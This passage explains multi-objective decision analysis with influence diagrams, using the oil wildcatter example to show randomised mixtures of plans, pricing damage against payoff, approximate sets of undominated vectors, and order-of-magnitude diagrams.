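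The extra vector, (0.5, 0.5), is the expected result if the decision maker tosses a coin and chooses (1,0) after heads and (0,1) after tails. Such mixtures are convex combinations, which are weighted averages whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The law holds again if two sets count as equivalent whenever they offer the same possibilities once these mixtures are allowed. Variable elimination then gives a correct result, provided that the program uses the corrected rule for decisions and not the printed one, which counts probabilities twice.

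Allowing mixtures can also shorten the list of plans. Suppose the wildcatter has a 0.9 probability of drilling without a test and otherwise does nothing. The expected damage is 12.78, the same as for testing and drilling only after a closed pattern, but the expected payoff is 18 instead of 11. The third plan in the table is therefore unnecessary if the wildcatter is willing to randomise.

It is also unnecessary if the wildcatter can put a fixed price on damage, because the problem then has a single utility and the ordinary algorithm solves it. Testing, then drilling if the pattern is closed or open, is best if a unit of damage costs less than about 0.74 units of payoff. Drilling without a test is best between 0.74 and 1.41, and doing nothing is best above that.

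If the user cannot say how much of one objective to trade for another, the number of undominated vectors can become the main obstacle. A choice between two actions after an observation with m values can already produce 2^m such vectors, one for each way of assigning actions to values, and later eliminations combine these sets of vectors further. Marinescu, Razak and Wilson found that the full set was often too large to compute.

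They propose two ways to reduce the number of vectors. One keeps a smaller set that comes within a chosen percentage of every undominated vector. With a tolerance of 12.5%, for example, drilling without a test can replace the plan with the highest payoff, because 20 × 1.125 = 22.5 and the damage is lower. The other rules out more vectors using any trade-offs the user says are acceptable. In their experiments on random diagrams, both made much larger problems solvable.

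### Orders of magnitude

Marinescu and Wilson adapt the method for users who cannot give exact numbers. Their order-of-magnitude diagrams replace each probability and utility with a sign and a power of a chosen base. With a base of ten, payoffs of −70, 50 and 200 become −10, 10 and 100, and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 all become 1. When the program adds two values with different powers, it keeps the one with the larger power. If the powers are equal but the signs are opposite, the sign of the result is unknown.

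Drilling without a test then has a value of −10 + 10 + 100, which counts as 100. Testing first also comes to 100, which is why the two plans tied earlier. In their version of the problem, a user who broke the tie the wrong way would get 20, less than half of the MEU of 42.75.

A coarser scale can hide even larger differences. On a scale of powers of a thousand, all three payoffs have the same magnitude, and the sign of the total is unknown. One of the 128 policies that tie on this scale is to pay for the test and drill only after results that make drilling unprofitable. That policy has an expected utility of −42.75.
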